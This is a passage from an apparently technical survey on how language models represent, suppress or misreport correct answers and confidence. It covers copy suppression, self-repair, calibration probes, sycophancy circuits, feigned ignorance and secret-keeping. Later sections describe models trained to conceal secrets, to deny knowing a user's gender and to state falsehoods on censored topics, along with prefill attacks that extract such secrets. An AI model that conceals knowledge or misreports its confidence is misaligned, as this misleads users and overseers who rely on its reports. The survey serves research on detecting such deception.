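Attention head L10H7 lowers the probability of any word the model is about to copy, but researchers first studied it on a task where this looked like a bias towards wrong answers. The task uses sentences that introduce two people, such as John and Mary, and break off just as Mary gives something to someone. The right next word is "John". Heads in earlier layers copy "John" towards the output, and L10H7 consistently lowers its probability, though not enough to change the answer. Only tests on ordinary text showed that the head does the same to other copied words.

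### Self-repair and misleading ablations

Ablating the heads that copy "John" does less damage than expected, because later components partly make up for the loss. This is called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as follows:

self-repair = change in the answer's logit − change in the ablated head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later components have repaired 0.3.

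Suppression is one way this happens. Suppose an early head adds 1.0 to a logit, which causes a later component to subtract 0.7. Ablating the early head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In the sentence about John, McDougall and colleagues attributed 39 percent of the repair to two suppressing heads that had less to suppress. Other heads, called backup heads, began copying the name.

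Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families on ordinary text, though it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. The final normalization accounted for some of it, because removing a head often reduces the norm of the residual stream, which enlarges the remaining logits. By a rough estimate, this made up for about 30 percent of a head's direct effect. Individual neurons in the last MLP also contributed by suppressing less once the head was removed, and which neurons did so varied by prompt.

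Self-repair can hide the effect of a suppressor, as it can for a component that supports the answer. When a researcher ablates L10H7, the token it would have suppressed is still strongly predicted going into the next layer, where a second suppressing head often pushes it down instead. So a component may have been suppressing the missing answer even if ablating it doesn't bring the answer back.

Ablating components together can reveal what single ablations miss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks the heads of GPT-2 Small by importance and checks whether the ranking picks out eight known backup heads. The AUC was 0.60 when the ranking used single ablations and 0.94 when it used how much each head's importance grew after the three main copying heads were removed. Rushing and Nanda advise against setting components to zero, because this can greatly change the length of the residual stream,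 and suggest holding the normalization fixed during the ablation.

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does. On their account, the components that seem to step in after an ablation were opposing the ablated one all along. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether simple statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the margin between "true" and "false". Ahmad and colleagues turned the signal in these neurons down gradually and measured how much other neurons contributed to the right verdict:

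contribution = own effect + gain × strength of the signal

The signal's strength is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. A neuron with an own effect of 0.5 and a gain of −2 lowers the margin by 1.5 in the normal model and raises it by 0.5 when the signal is gone. The contributions of such neurons changed roughly in a straight line with the signal's strength. They would have stayed flat and then jumped if the neurons only switched on after damage. Of 81 neurons and other directions that the signal could reach, 52 had a reliably negative gain and 16 a positive one.

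Those proportions don't apply to the models as a whole, because Ahmad and colleagues chose directions that raise or lower words for truth and falsity. Their explanation is also better supported for this task than for self-repair in general. But the result is directly relevant to honesty because, in all four models, some neurons push against the correct verdict on plain facts that the models get right, and these neurons push harder when the signal for that verdict is stronger.

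### When late layers copy a wrong answer

In the cases so far, the suppression either helps or leaves the right answer ranked first. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, studied a case where late layers make the answer worse. They gave models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, and then a new case. In some prompts all the labels were wrong in a consistent way. For instance, every positive sentence was labeled "negative".

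Through the early layers, the logit lens gave similar accuracy whether the labels were right or wrong. The two accuracies diverged after a certain layer, which was at the same depth on almost every dataset. With wrong labels, accuracy then fell over the remaining layers, a pattern Halawi and colleagues call "overthinking". They set the cutoff for each label at its median probability, so a misplaced cutoff is unlikely to have caused this pattern.

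They then zeroed the later parts of three models. The table shows average accuracy over 14 datasets, in percent, with a standard error of about 1.5 points.

| Model | False labels, full model | Late attention heads off | Late MLPs off | Late layers off | Correct labels, full model | Correct labels, late layers off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
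| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 44.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 46.1 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

In GPT-J, switching off the late attention heads recovered about ten points, almost as much as removing the late layers entirely. In GPT-NeoX the differences are too small to mean much.

Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect to "false induction heads", which attend to the labels of similar earlier examples and copy them. Five such heads in GPT-J raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the true label's. Ablating them narrowed the accuracy gap between prompts with true and false examples by 39 percent on average, while ablating five random heads barely narrowed it. The researchers chose the heads using a toy task about plants, sports and animals, but ablating them also worked on sentiment and news-topic tasks, so the heads seem to copy labels whatever the subject.

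These heads mainly promote the wrong answer rather than suppress the right one. Both mechanisms make the right answer less probable, so a researcher can't distinguish them from a lens curve of probabilities. Comparing each answer's logit with the average logit over the vocabulary does distinguish them.

The model also may not have made a mistake. Forty consistent examples could be read as an instruction to use the labels in a new way, which would make the false label the correct continuation. Halawi and colleagues tested this by replacing "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B". The middle layers then did no better than chance, so the ordinary meaning of the labels matters. This shows that the middle layers favour the true label, but the final answer may still not be meant as a claim about the sentence.

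*In-Context Fixation* (2026) reports a similar reversal in the newer Llama-3.2-1B. At layers 9 to 11, the lens recovered the correct answer almost every time with both misleading and control prompts. By layer 14, its success rate had fallen to 0 percent with misleading prompts and 49 percent with control prompts, so about half of the fall happened without misleading labels. Patching activations at five layers closed 89 percent of the gap between the two kinds of prompt, so the evidence for the reversal doesn't come from the lens alone. The pattern may not hold in larger models, since Pandey found no peak in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-70B on prompts where a user states a wrong opinion.

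Switching off the heads responsible could also do harm. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) links them to heads that let a model learn an unusual rule from examples, such as adding one to every sum. The paper questions whether zeroing the responsible heads is a good way to make models more truthful.

### Tests for a suspected suppressor

Token-specific suppression is ordinary, so finding it isn't evidence of concealment. The next thing to check is accuracy on the inputs where the component is most active, including those where the suppressed token is wrong. Average accuracy over all text isn't enough, because a component like L10H7 has much of its effect on a small share of predictions.

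A component that makes answers worse may simply be a flaw. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) examines models that miscount the letters in a word. Probes could find the right count inside the model, but the last layers lowered its probability. Most of the reduction came from the final MLP, which removed about 7.5 percent of the correct answer's probability. The effect varied a lot between words, and it is hard to see what a model would gain from hiding how many times a letter occurs.

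We still need to know whether the suppression depends on the topic, the audience or the consequences. Some dependence on the prompt is innocent, because a user can ask the model to avoid a word. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tests such instructions in a 28-layer model. When the model obeyed, the word's probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell, whereas it kept rising when the model disobeyed.

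Repeated sequences of random tokens can be a good test of whether a component's suppression depends on topic, because they have no topic. On these sequences, L10H7 suppresses the token that came next in the earlier repetition more than any other head in GPT-2 Small does. To test a suspected component, a researcher could compare its effect on sentences with the same structure about sensitive and neutral subjects, then repeat the comparison with a different stated audience.

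The comparison must also account for how strongly the model was predicting the token beforehand. Copy suppression and the neurons that Ahmad and colleagues studied both push a token down more when the model predicts it more strongly. If a model is 90 percent sure of an answer about its developer and 50 percent sure of one about a stranger, such a component will be more active on the developer question even if the subject itself has no effect on it. The researcher should therefore match the questions by the strength of the prediction just before the component acts. If the component still lowers the right answer more on one subject or for one audience, it is worth checking whether the model's reply misleads anyone.

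## Hedging in words and the confidence behind it

A model can also express doubt in words, such as "I think", "70 percent sure" or "I don't know". It generates these words the same way it generates any others, so the confidence they express needn't match its token probabilities. It might give "Canberra" a probability of 55 percent and then write that it is 95 percent sure. Or it might write "I'm not sure" while giving each of those words a probability of 99 percent.

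Entropy neurons flatten the probabilities of all tokens together, so they don't specifically favour hedging words such as "perhaps". Mismatches between a model's wording and its token probabilities are therefore unsurprising, and someone who finds one needs to know how the model arrives at its stated confidence before suspecting it of misreporting.

### How a model arrives at a stated confidence

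*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, traces how Gemma 3 27B arrives at the confidence it states. Gemma answered trivia questions in a few words, then rated its confidence by choosing from a list of phrases. It might work out the rating only when the prompt asks for one, or it might assess its answer straight away and retrieve the result later.

The evidence favours the second account. The researchers took Gemma's activations at the line break right after an answer it had rated low and pasted them in after an answer it had rated high. Gemma then rated the second answer lower, and the drop was larger than when both answers had high ratings. The line break comes before the request for a rating, so Gemma had already assessed the answer.

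The rating isn't just a readout of the token probabilities either. The final vector at the last position before the answer determines the probabilities for the answer's first token, but interfering with the activations at that position had no effect on the rating. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10 percent of the variation in ratings, while activations at the line break explained 38 percent. Despite this extra information, the ratings were worse than the average token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

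### Forecasts that sound too sure

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained further to predict events. The model reads news articles, reasons in writing, and gives an answer with a probability that the answer is right. The researchers trained probes at each of its 36 layers to predict whether the forecast would turn out correct.

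The signal was strongest in layers 19 to 24. This roughly agrees with *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (Miao, Cho and Ungar, 2026), which found the most useful information about correct multiple-choice answers in layers 17 to 21 of another model. Most of the forecasting signal was present before the reasoning began, since a probe at the end of the prompt already had an AUC of about 0.76.

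Sarfati and colleagues then compared a layer-21 probe with the stated probabilities on 3,020 forecasts. The probe (0.756) and the stated probabilities (0.758) ranked the forecasts about equally well, but stated probabilities over 50 percent were too high. Forecasts stated at 93 percent were right 70 percent of the time, and those stated at 75 percent were right 44 percent of the time. The expected calibration error was 0.093 for the stated probabilities and 0.044 for the probe.

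Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the model has a well-calibrated internal confidence that its words distort. A simpler explanation for this model is that it states very high probabilities too readily. Training on labelled outcomes calibrated the probe's scores, but nobody had adjusted the stated probabilities in the same way. Anyone with a record of the model's past forecasts could correct for this, for example by reading "93 percent" as 70 percent.

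They tried such an adjustment on mathematics problems, using a version of Qwen3-8B trained for calibrated confidence. The adjusted statements had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), although the probe still ranked answers better than any output-based score did. The forecasting result was stronger for GLM-4.5-Air, a general-purpose model, where the probe's AUC was 0.11 higher than that of the stated confidence, even after the researchers excluded forecasts whose reasoning had revealed the probability. Rescaling can't close a gap in ranking, so that model's stated confidence lacked some information about accuracy.

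Sarfati and colleagues tested how much the written reasoning contributes by giving the 32-billion-parameter version of the forecaster an empty reasoning block, which forced it to answer at once. On 67 percent of questions, it gave the same answer that it most often gave after reasoning. Its stated confidence barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.90), and its accuracy was only 1.9 points lower. When the immediate answer was wrong, the right one was usually not among the model's candidates, which suggests that the model didn't know the answer rather than that it withheld it. However, the probe results came from the smaller model, so the two sets of results describe different networks.

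They also call their probes "lie detectors", which goes too far. When they removed one news article from the prompt, the stated probability moved by more than five points in 460 cases. In 107 of these, the written reasoning changed no more than it does between repeated runs. The probe's estimate usually moved in the same direction as the stated probability, even in those 107 cases, so the model did report its changed confidence. The written reasoning left out why the confidence changed, which makes it a poor explanation but doesn't show that the model was hiding anything.

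### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

A model might also state the wrong confidence because it never uses the information it has about its own accuracy. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) tested this on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using three kinds of prompt. The first asked only for a solution, the second asked the model only to rate its chance of solving the problem, and the third asked for a rating followed by a solution.

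In Qwen2.5-7B, a linear probe on the solution-only activations predicted how often the model would get a question right over 50 attempts, with a correlation of 0.80. A second probe predicted the model's stated confidence from the rating-only activations. The two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04 at every layer.

That figure alone is limited evidence, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. Miao and Ungar therefore compared sets of ten directions for each quantity. The average angle between the sets was 76 to 80 degrees, depending on the layer, compared with 79 degrees for random sets. This is better evidence that the model represents its accuracy and its stated confidence separately.

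They also compared the average difference in activations between high and low confidence with the average difference between high and low accuracy. The cosine between these two directions reached +0.26 with the rating-only prompt. It reached −0.63 with the combined prompt, so the activity that went with higher stated confidence also went with lower accuracy. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", but the rating comes first in the combined prompt, and they read the activations before the model had written anything. Written reasoning therefore can't have caused the reversal, though preparing to solve the problem might have. An investigator should ask for confidence both with and without a solution, because the prompt format alone may change the result.

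The confidence direction affects how much confidence the model states. Adding it to the residual stream raised Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 45 to 86 percent, and subtracting the same amount lowered it to 18 percent. A direction found on mathematics problems also changed stated confidence on trivia, though the effect on Qwen was much smaller.

Miao and Ungar used this to repair the models' calibration. For each question, the accuracy probe estimated the probability that the answer was right, and they chose the steering strength that would make the model state roughly that probability. The table shows the expected calibration error on mathematics problems.

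| Model | Token probability | Stated confidence | Stated confidence after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.684 | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.735 | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.750 | 0.360 | 0.107 |

The improvement is large, but the probe supplied the connection between accuracy and stated confidence, which it learned from labelled answers. The models may be overconfident because they never used that information in their ratings, rather than because they concealed it.

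### Role-sensitive neurons

A model that replies "I don't know" may still be able to answer. In *Role-Sensitive Neurons*, Huang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three chat models multiple-choice exam questions with an extra option, "I am not sure". The prompt told the model it was either an honest expert in the subject or an honest non-expert.

| Model | Role | "Not sure" | Right, out of all questions | Right, out of those answered |
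|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Non-expert | 44.8 | 38.7 | 69.3 |
| Llama3-8B | Expert | 6.9 | 63.0 | 67.2 |
| Mistral-7B | Non-expert | 72.7 | 21.2 | 76.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Expert | 24.7 | 50.1 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Non-expert | 29.9 | 52.5 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Expert | 14.3 | 63.4 | 73.9 |

The non-expert role made all three models decline many more questions. The accuracy of the answers Llama and Qwen did give hardly changed, so these two models weren't declining only the questions they would have got wrong.

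To find what controls this, Huang and colleagues took the questions on which the two roles led to different choices. At each layer, they averaged the difference between the two residual streams at the end of the prompt, then kept the 0.5 percent of entries that differed most, about 20 of 4,096 per layer in Llama. These "role-sensitive neurons" are entries in the residual stream, not neurons in an MLP. The roles differed most in the middle layers (11 to 19 of Llama's 32), well before the final layer, where entropy neurons act.

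When Huang and colleagues added four times this difference in the middle layers of the "non-expert" Llama, "not sure" replies fell from 44.8 to 3.7 percent, while changing random entries had little effect. Per 100 questions, Llama gave 41 fewer "not sure" replies, about 25 more right answers and 16 more wrong ones. About 60 percent of the extra answers were right, compared with 69 percent of the answers it gave before the change. The questions it had declined were a bit harder, but it could have answered most of them correctly. Subtracting three times the difference raised "not sure" replies to 65.1 percent.

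Amplifying these entries also makes a model more decisive when it lacks the knowledge. Mistral-7B knew the least of the three models, judging by its exam scores. With no role in the prompt, amplification sharply lowered the entropy of its answers on a harder exam, yet its accuracy fell from 31.7 to 28.3 percent. Huang and colleagues call this "unwarranted certainty". Removing a hedge this way therefore doesn't show that the model held an answer unless the new answers are right more often than guesses would be.

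Committing to an answer and using hedging words are also partly separate behaviors. In 300 written mathematics solutions, amplification raised Llama's count of assertive phrases from 334 to 427, but its count of hedging words also rose, from 13 to 22. Qwen's count of hedging words fell from 596 to 539.

### How to judge a hedge

A single "probably" tells an investigator very little. Many of them can be scored by collecting the answers in which the model wrote "probably" and counting how many were right. If it is right 95 percent of the time both when it writes "probably" and when it writes "certainly", the choice of word is just style. For numerical confidence, the calculation is:

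shortfall = accuracy − stated confidence

The investigator then compares the shortfall across topics. Suppose two models answer questions about astronomy and about their developer's products, with these results in percent:

| Model and topic | Accuracy | Probe's estimate | Stated confidence | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, astronomy | 85 | 84 | 60 | 25 |
| A, developer's products | 85 | 83 | 60 | 25 |
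| B, astronomy | 85 | 84 | 84 | 1 |
| B, developer's products | 85 | 83 | 55 | 30 |

Model A understates its confidence by the same amount on both topics. Training in modest wording would explain this, and a user could correct for it by adding 25 points. A general habit of understatement can't explain model B, which states its confidence accurately on astronomy and has nearly the same internal estimate for both topics. The investigator needs enough questions to distinguish small differences from chance, because at 85 percent accuracy, 50 questions give a standard error of about 5 points.

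Training can easily produce a model like A. *Apertus* (2025), a report on a family of open models, includes instructions for an assistant to use words such as "I guess" and "probably" when a question is unfamiliar. If a model learns these words better than it learns when to use them, it will hedge on things it knows. Villuri and colleagues point out that training on human preferences rewards what people see in the answer and doesn't directly supervise the internal states behind it.

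Training can make a model underconfident even when it has nothing to do with factual questions. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained models on a few hundred reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written as if by someone who feels incapable. On factual questions they could answer correctly, these models were about three to six times as likely to reply "I don't know" as models trained on reactions from someone who feels capable. If the model knows the answer, that reply is false and therefore a misreport in the sense used here. But it isn't evidence of concealment, because the training explains it regardless of the topic or the listener.

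A model can also hedge more on some topics without concealing anything, because people hedge more in some kinds of writing than in others. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) examines small models trained only to predict text. These models predicted text about unfamiliar subjects less well, but they didn't express significantly more doubt when asked about them. How often they hedged seemed to follow the conventions of their training text. The test used only 10 to 30 questions per language, so it could have missed a modest difference. Even so, model B might hedge about products because it learned from cautious corporate writing.

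The test for concealment, which varies the audience or the consequences, can check whether corporate style explains model B's hedging. If the model hedges with customers but answers engineers plainly, while the probe's estimate stays the same, that explanation is much weaker. Hedging that appears only when a plain answer would have bad consequences for the model or its developer points to misreporting, because ordinary underconfidence should not depend on those consequences.

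A careful adviser also hedges more when a mistake could hurt someone, so the best test questions are ones where the true answer is inconvenient but a wrong answer would do no harm. The model's own explanation for its doubt isn't reliable. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) reports that models asked to choose a reason for their uncertainty tended to pick missing documents or an ambiguous question instead of their own limits.

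### Feigned ignorance and deliberate vagueness

Few experiments have studied feigned uncertainty, and in most of them the researchers told or trained the model to feign it. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) made models hide what they knew about a topic, such as athletes or wars, and then trained a classifier to recognize these models from short stories on unrelated subjects.

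The classifier identified over 95 percent of the stories correctly when the models had been trained to hide a topic, probably because the training had made their writing more repetitive. When the models were only prompted to hide one, its accuracy was at most 73 percent, even with examples from the same model. For models with more than 70 billion parameters, it was no better than chance. Ten computer science students identified 64 percent of the prompted cases and 70 percent of the trained ones, but they often disagreed with one another.

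These results show that an auditor who doesn't know which topic to ask about can't count on a general change in style to reveal feigned ignorance in large models. A model told to hide facts about athletes may have no reason to write differently about dragons. But the results don't show that feigned ignorance is undetectable. Once the auditor has a topic and a set of candidate answers, Dingeto's recognition test can help distinguish hiding from ignorance.

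Vagueness is harder to test because it gives no definite answer to check. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, define "strategic vagueness" as wording such as "some experts believe" or "it depends" that avoids any claim someone could prove false. They gave three publicly available models five prompts likely to produce such wording, and each model used it at least once. This shows that such replies occur, but not how often. It also doesn't show that they are strategic, since the annotators saw only the text and couldn't tell whether the model had a definite answer to avoid.

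Some games give players a reason to be vague. In The Chameleon, players who know a secret word give each other hints while trying to keep the word from a player who doesn't know it. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025) found that models gave away too much and usually lost. Steering their hidden states made them conceal more than instructions alone did. *SNEAK* (2026), a benchmark based on a similar task, found that models still had trouble informing an ally without informing a rival. Newer models may do better, and a model that plays poorly when told to conceal may still have learned to be vague in training.

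Neither Ashok and colleagues nor Srivastav and colleagues compared the replies with the models' internal confidence, so their results can't show whether that confidence stays the same when a model feigns doubt.

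## When a model computes the right answer and gives another

Wrong answers are easier to study than feigned doubt, because a researcher can compare them with the same model's answers under other conditions. Most known cases involve a user who states a false belief, a model trained to withhold something, or a prompt with a misleading hint. These cases are the natural ones to compare doubtful cases against, although some are weaker examples than they first appear.

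### Agreeing with a user's mistake

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with a user even when the user is wrong. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models of around 7 billion parameters each multiple-choice exam questions with an added opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B", that always favoured a randomly chosen wrong option. On average, the models picked the user's option 63.7 percent of the time. This rate changed little whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert, but it fell when the prompt attributed the opinion to someone else ("they believe").

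To see where the opinion took effect, Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. At each layer they scored every option on a scale from 0 to 1:

score = (option's logit − lowest logit) / (highest logit − lowest logit)

Without the user's opinion, Llama came to favour the right answer around layers 16 to 19. With the opinion, it moved towards the user's option, which dominated from about layer 19. Wang and colleagues call this an override of learned knowledge, but they also report that the model never strongly preferred the right answer when the opinion was present. The opinion seems to have kept that preference from forming. False induction heads are a better example of an override because they act after the middle layers have begun to favour the true label.

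Wang and colleagues then patched activations in both directions. Pasting an activation from the run without the opinion into the run with it cut Llama's agreement by 36 percent, and the reverse swap raised agreement to 47 percent. But they patched layer 32, the last layer. The output depends only on what leaves that layer, so this is nearly the same as pasting in the other run's answer. The result confirms that the two runs end in different states but doesn't show where the opinion changed the answer. A patch around layer 19 would have been more informative.

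The 63.7 percent also includes questions that the models would have got wrong anyway. A model that doesn't know the answer and accepts a suggestion isn't hiding anything. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) avoids this problem in its sycophancy data by keeping only facts that a model judges correctly.

### The heads that respond to false claims

Pandey tested whether models notice the user's error, using twelve open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In the sycophancy task, a user stated an answer to a trivia question and asked, "Am I correct?" In the factual task, the model judged whether a statement about a different trivia question was true or false. For each task, Pandey ranked the attention heads by how differently they responded to false and true claims:

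importance = length of (average output for false claims − average output for true claims)

The top heads for sycophancy and factual judgement were largely the same. In Gemma-2-2B, the two tasks shared 13 of their top 15 heads, when chance would give about one. Across the twelve models, the overlap ranged from 40 to 87 percent, with a median of 67 percent. Tasks about sentiment and topic shared far fewer heads with sycophancy. In a third task, where the prompt told the model to lie, the top heads overlapped with those for sycophancy by 25 to 74 percent in the seven models tested.

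In the experiment described earlier, Pandey silenced the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B. This raised the model's agreement with false beliefs from 28 to 81 percent, while its accuracy on the true-or-false questions went from 69 to 70 percent. The heads therefore help Gemma correct users, but it can judge isolated facts without them. If the heads caused sycophancy, silencing them would have reduced that agreement.

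Pandey concludes from these results that sycophantic models "register the error and agree anyway". This would require the error signal to be present when the model agrees, and the experiments don't establish that it is. The phrase doesn't imply intent, and neither does Pandey's use of "lying".

One problem is that the head rankings average over all the prompts. Gemma corrected the user in 72 percent of cases, so those cases alone could produce the difference between false and true claims. In the other 28 percent, the model may not have detected any error.

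The accuracy figures are consistent with this. Guessing gets half of true-or-false questions right, so a model that knew 38 percent of the facts and guessed the rest would score 69 percent. All of the false beliefs that the unaltered Gemma accepted could therefore have been about facts it didn't know. By the same reasoning, Gemma knew about 40 percent of the facts after the heads were silenced, but it accepted 81 percent of the false beliefs. If the two sets of questions were equally hard, at least 21 percent of the false beliefs were ones it accepted despite knowing the facts. So the altered model probably did agree with claims it could recognize as false.

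Pandey also used the logit lens to compare prompts where the model ended up agreeing and prompts where it disagreed. In Gemma, the difference in how strongly the model favoured the right answer peaked at 20.1 at layer 19 of 26, then shrank to 8.9 at the output. Pandey takes the peak as a sign that the model computed the right answer and later overrode it. But if the model had computed the right answer equally well on both sets of prompts, the difference would have been small in the middle layers and grown later. Instead, it was already large by layer 19. The model may still have favoured the right answer on both sets at that point, but the difference alone doesn't show whether it did. In Llama-3.1-70B, the difference was largest at the last layer, which could mean a late override or a decision that builds up gradually.

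Qwen3-8B is a harder case for the theory. It agreed with every false belief, and silencing its shared heads lowered agreement by 61 points instead of raising it. Its factual accuracy stayed at 50 percent, which Pandey counts as preserved, but 50 percent is chance. A probe trained on the sycophancy prompts still separated true from false statements in the factual task with an AUC of 0.85, so the model contained information about which were true. Its behavior closely resembles that of the small Qwen model that answered YES to every logic question. A badly placed cutoff could explain both the constant agreement and the chance accuracy, and measuring the margin would show whether it does.

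### What remains after training reduces sycophancy

The shared heads remained after training that made models much less sycophantic. Llama-3.3-70B has the same base weights as Llama-3.1-70B but newer post-training. Pandey found that it agreed with false beliefs 3.5 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the older model, while the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. Removing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream raised agreement by 27 points in the newer model and 10.5 in the older one.

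Pandey also trained two smaller models to disagree with mistaken users. Agreement fell from 28 to 2 percent in Mistral-7B and from 52 to 28 percent in Gemma-2-2B. In each model, the AUC of a probe trained on sycophancy prompts and tested on factual statements changed by less than 0.03. The probe barely changed in control models trained on the same prompts with shuffled preferences.

Pandey describes this as training that "masks" the circuit without removing it, which suggests that the tendency to agree is still there but hidden. A more ordinary explanation is that a model needs the information these heads carry about whether a claim is false in order to correct people. We should therefore expect that information to survive training that teaches the model to correct people more often. Removing the direction may do more damage in Llama-3.3 because that model uses it more.

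A researcher could test the original claim properly by taking facts that a model repeatedly gets right under neutral conditions, selecting the prompts where it still agrees with a false belief, and checking for the error signal on those prompts alone. Strengthening the signal should then make the model disagree.

### Has the user changed the model's mind?

A model that had the right answer at first may have changed it after reading the user's claim. If so, it no longer has the right answer when it agrees with the user, so it is making a mistake rather than misreporting its answer.

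Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that much sycophancy works this way. They tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on exam questions each model had answered correctly, adding a claim that supported a plausible wrong option. The models also adopted false claims from someone other than the user, and did so more often when the source seemed reliable. When the user and a trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually followed the source.

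Shapira and colleagues also varied who would see the answer. One prompt said that the user would see it and might respond, and the other said that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim shifted the answers by a similar amount in both conditions, so there was little sign that the models were concealing a different answer from the user. The result is limited because both prompts also said that the score depended only on factual correctness, which may have weakened any incentive to please the user.

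Models that rejected users' suggestions more often also tended to reject good evidence. In a test where half of the suggestions would have corrected a wrong answer, Opus 5 adopted 21 percent of the user's suggestions and Sonnet 5 adopted 78 percent. For suggestions from credible sources, the figures were 27 and 98 percent. When Shapira and colleagues removed a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy from open-weight models, the models also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources.

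These results are compatible with Gemma's steady accuracy in Pandey's experiment. The true-or-false questions there contained no user opinion, so they can't show what the model judged after reading "I believe the answer is Sydney".

A model's agreement also doesn't show why it agreed. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) prompted a Gemma-2 model to play characters who agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. The replies were so similar that a classifier reading them identified the character only 57.8 percent of the time, but probes on the activations identified it perfectly from layer 14 onwards. The probes may largely have been detecting the character description in the prompt. Without those descriptions, a probe at layer 18 still separated the three types of agreement with 96.7 percent accuracy, but the situations then differed between types, so the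 probe may have recognized the kind of pressure rather than a reason for agreeing.

### Models trained to keep a secret

In studies of sycophancy, researchers have to infer what information the model has. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) removed this uncertainty in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* by training models to conceal secrets that the researchers already knew. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B to give hints about a word, such as "gold", without ever writing it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompts, so the model had to infer it from example hints.

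Another version learned that its user was a woman. It gave advice that suited a woman, but when the user asked about her gender, it replied that it had no information about it. This was clearly a misreport, because the model had relied on that information in its advice. A separate test confirmed that it could use the information on new questions where the right choice depended on gender.

The logit lens and sparse autoencoders sometimes revealed the secret while the model was denying it. To measure how useful these readings were, Cywiński and colleagues gave them to a smaller model that had to guess the secret. On ordinary questions, the readings improved its guesses in most settings. Readings from the original model, before it learned the secret, generally didn't help, so the tools alone didn't explain the improvement.

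The tools worked less well when someone asked for the secret directly, and they hardly helped with the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse such a request without using the secret, so its activations contain the secret in only a fraction of the replies. A denial may therefore involve no late suppression, and an investigator who finds no secret in the activations during a denial can't conclude that the model has none. Questions that require the model to use the secret are better for detecting it.

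A much simpler method worked better on two of the three kinds of model. Cywiński and colleagues wrote the start of the model's reply, for example "My secret is:", and let the model continue. Such methods succeeded over 90 percent of the time in extracting the user's gender and a hidden instruction that another model had learned to follow but not reveal. They worked less well on the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that token.

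Artificial secrets can make internal tools look more effective than they are. In an earlier version of the experiment, the training data for the word and gender models contained no unrelated conversations, and the models' activations became biased towards the secret. This made the internal methods unrealistically effective on the secret-word model, so the researchers added ten times as much ordinary chat data and repeated the tests.

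### Censored facts

Some publicly released models also withhold facts because of their training. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Chinese models that often refuse, deflect or state falsehoods about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. For instance, when asked how policies in Xinjiang had affected Uyghur traditions, a Qwen3 model replied that the government had always protected them. On other attempts, Qwen3 models sometimes answered such questions accurately.

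The test used 90 questions that tended to produce false answers, and over 1,500 relevant facts. Casademunt and colleagues took the facts from repeated answers by GPT-4.1-mini and had another model check them. They asked the tested model each question ten times and counted a fact as recovered if the answers stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it.

Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking normally revealed 26 percent of the facts about the censored subjects. It revealed 73 percent after training on examples in which an assistant answered honestly despite instructions to deceive, or admitted an earlier deception. None of the examples concerned the censored subjects, so the model must have already known many of the facts it had left out.

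But the gain doesn't show that the model learned a general rule of honesty, because training on ordinary chat data also made its answers more truthful, perhaps by disrupting the censorship training. Filling the prompt with unrelated conversations helped too. Training on the same chat questions with answers written by a DeepSeek model made its answers less truthful, so the source of the training answers matters as well as their subject.

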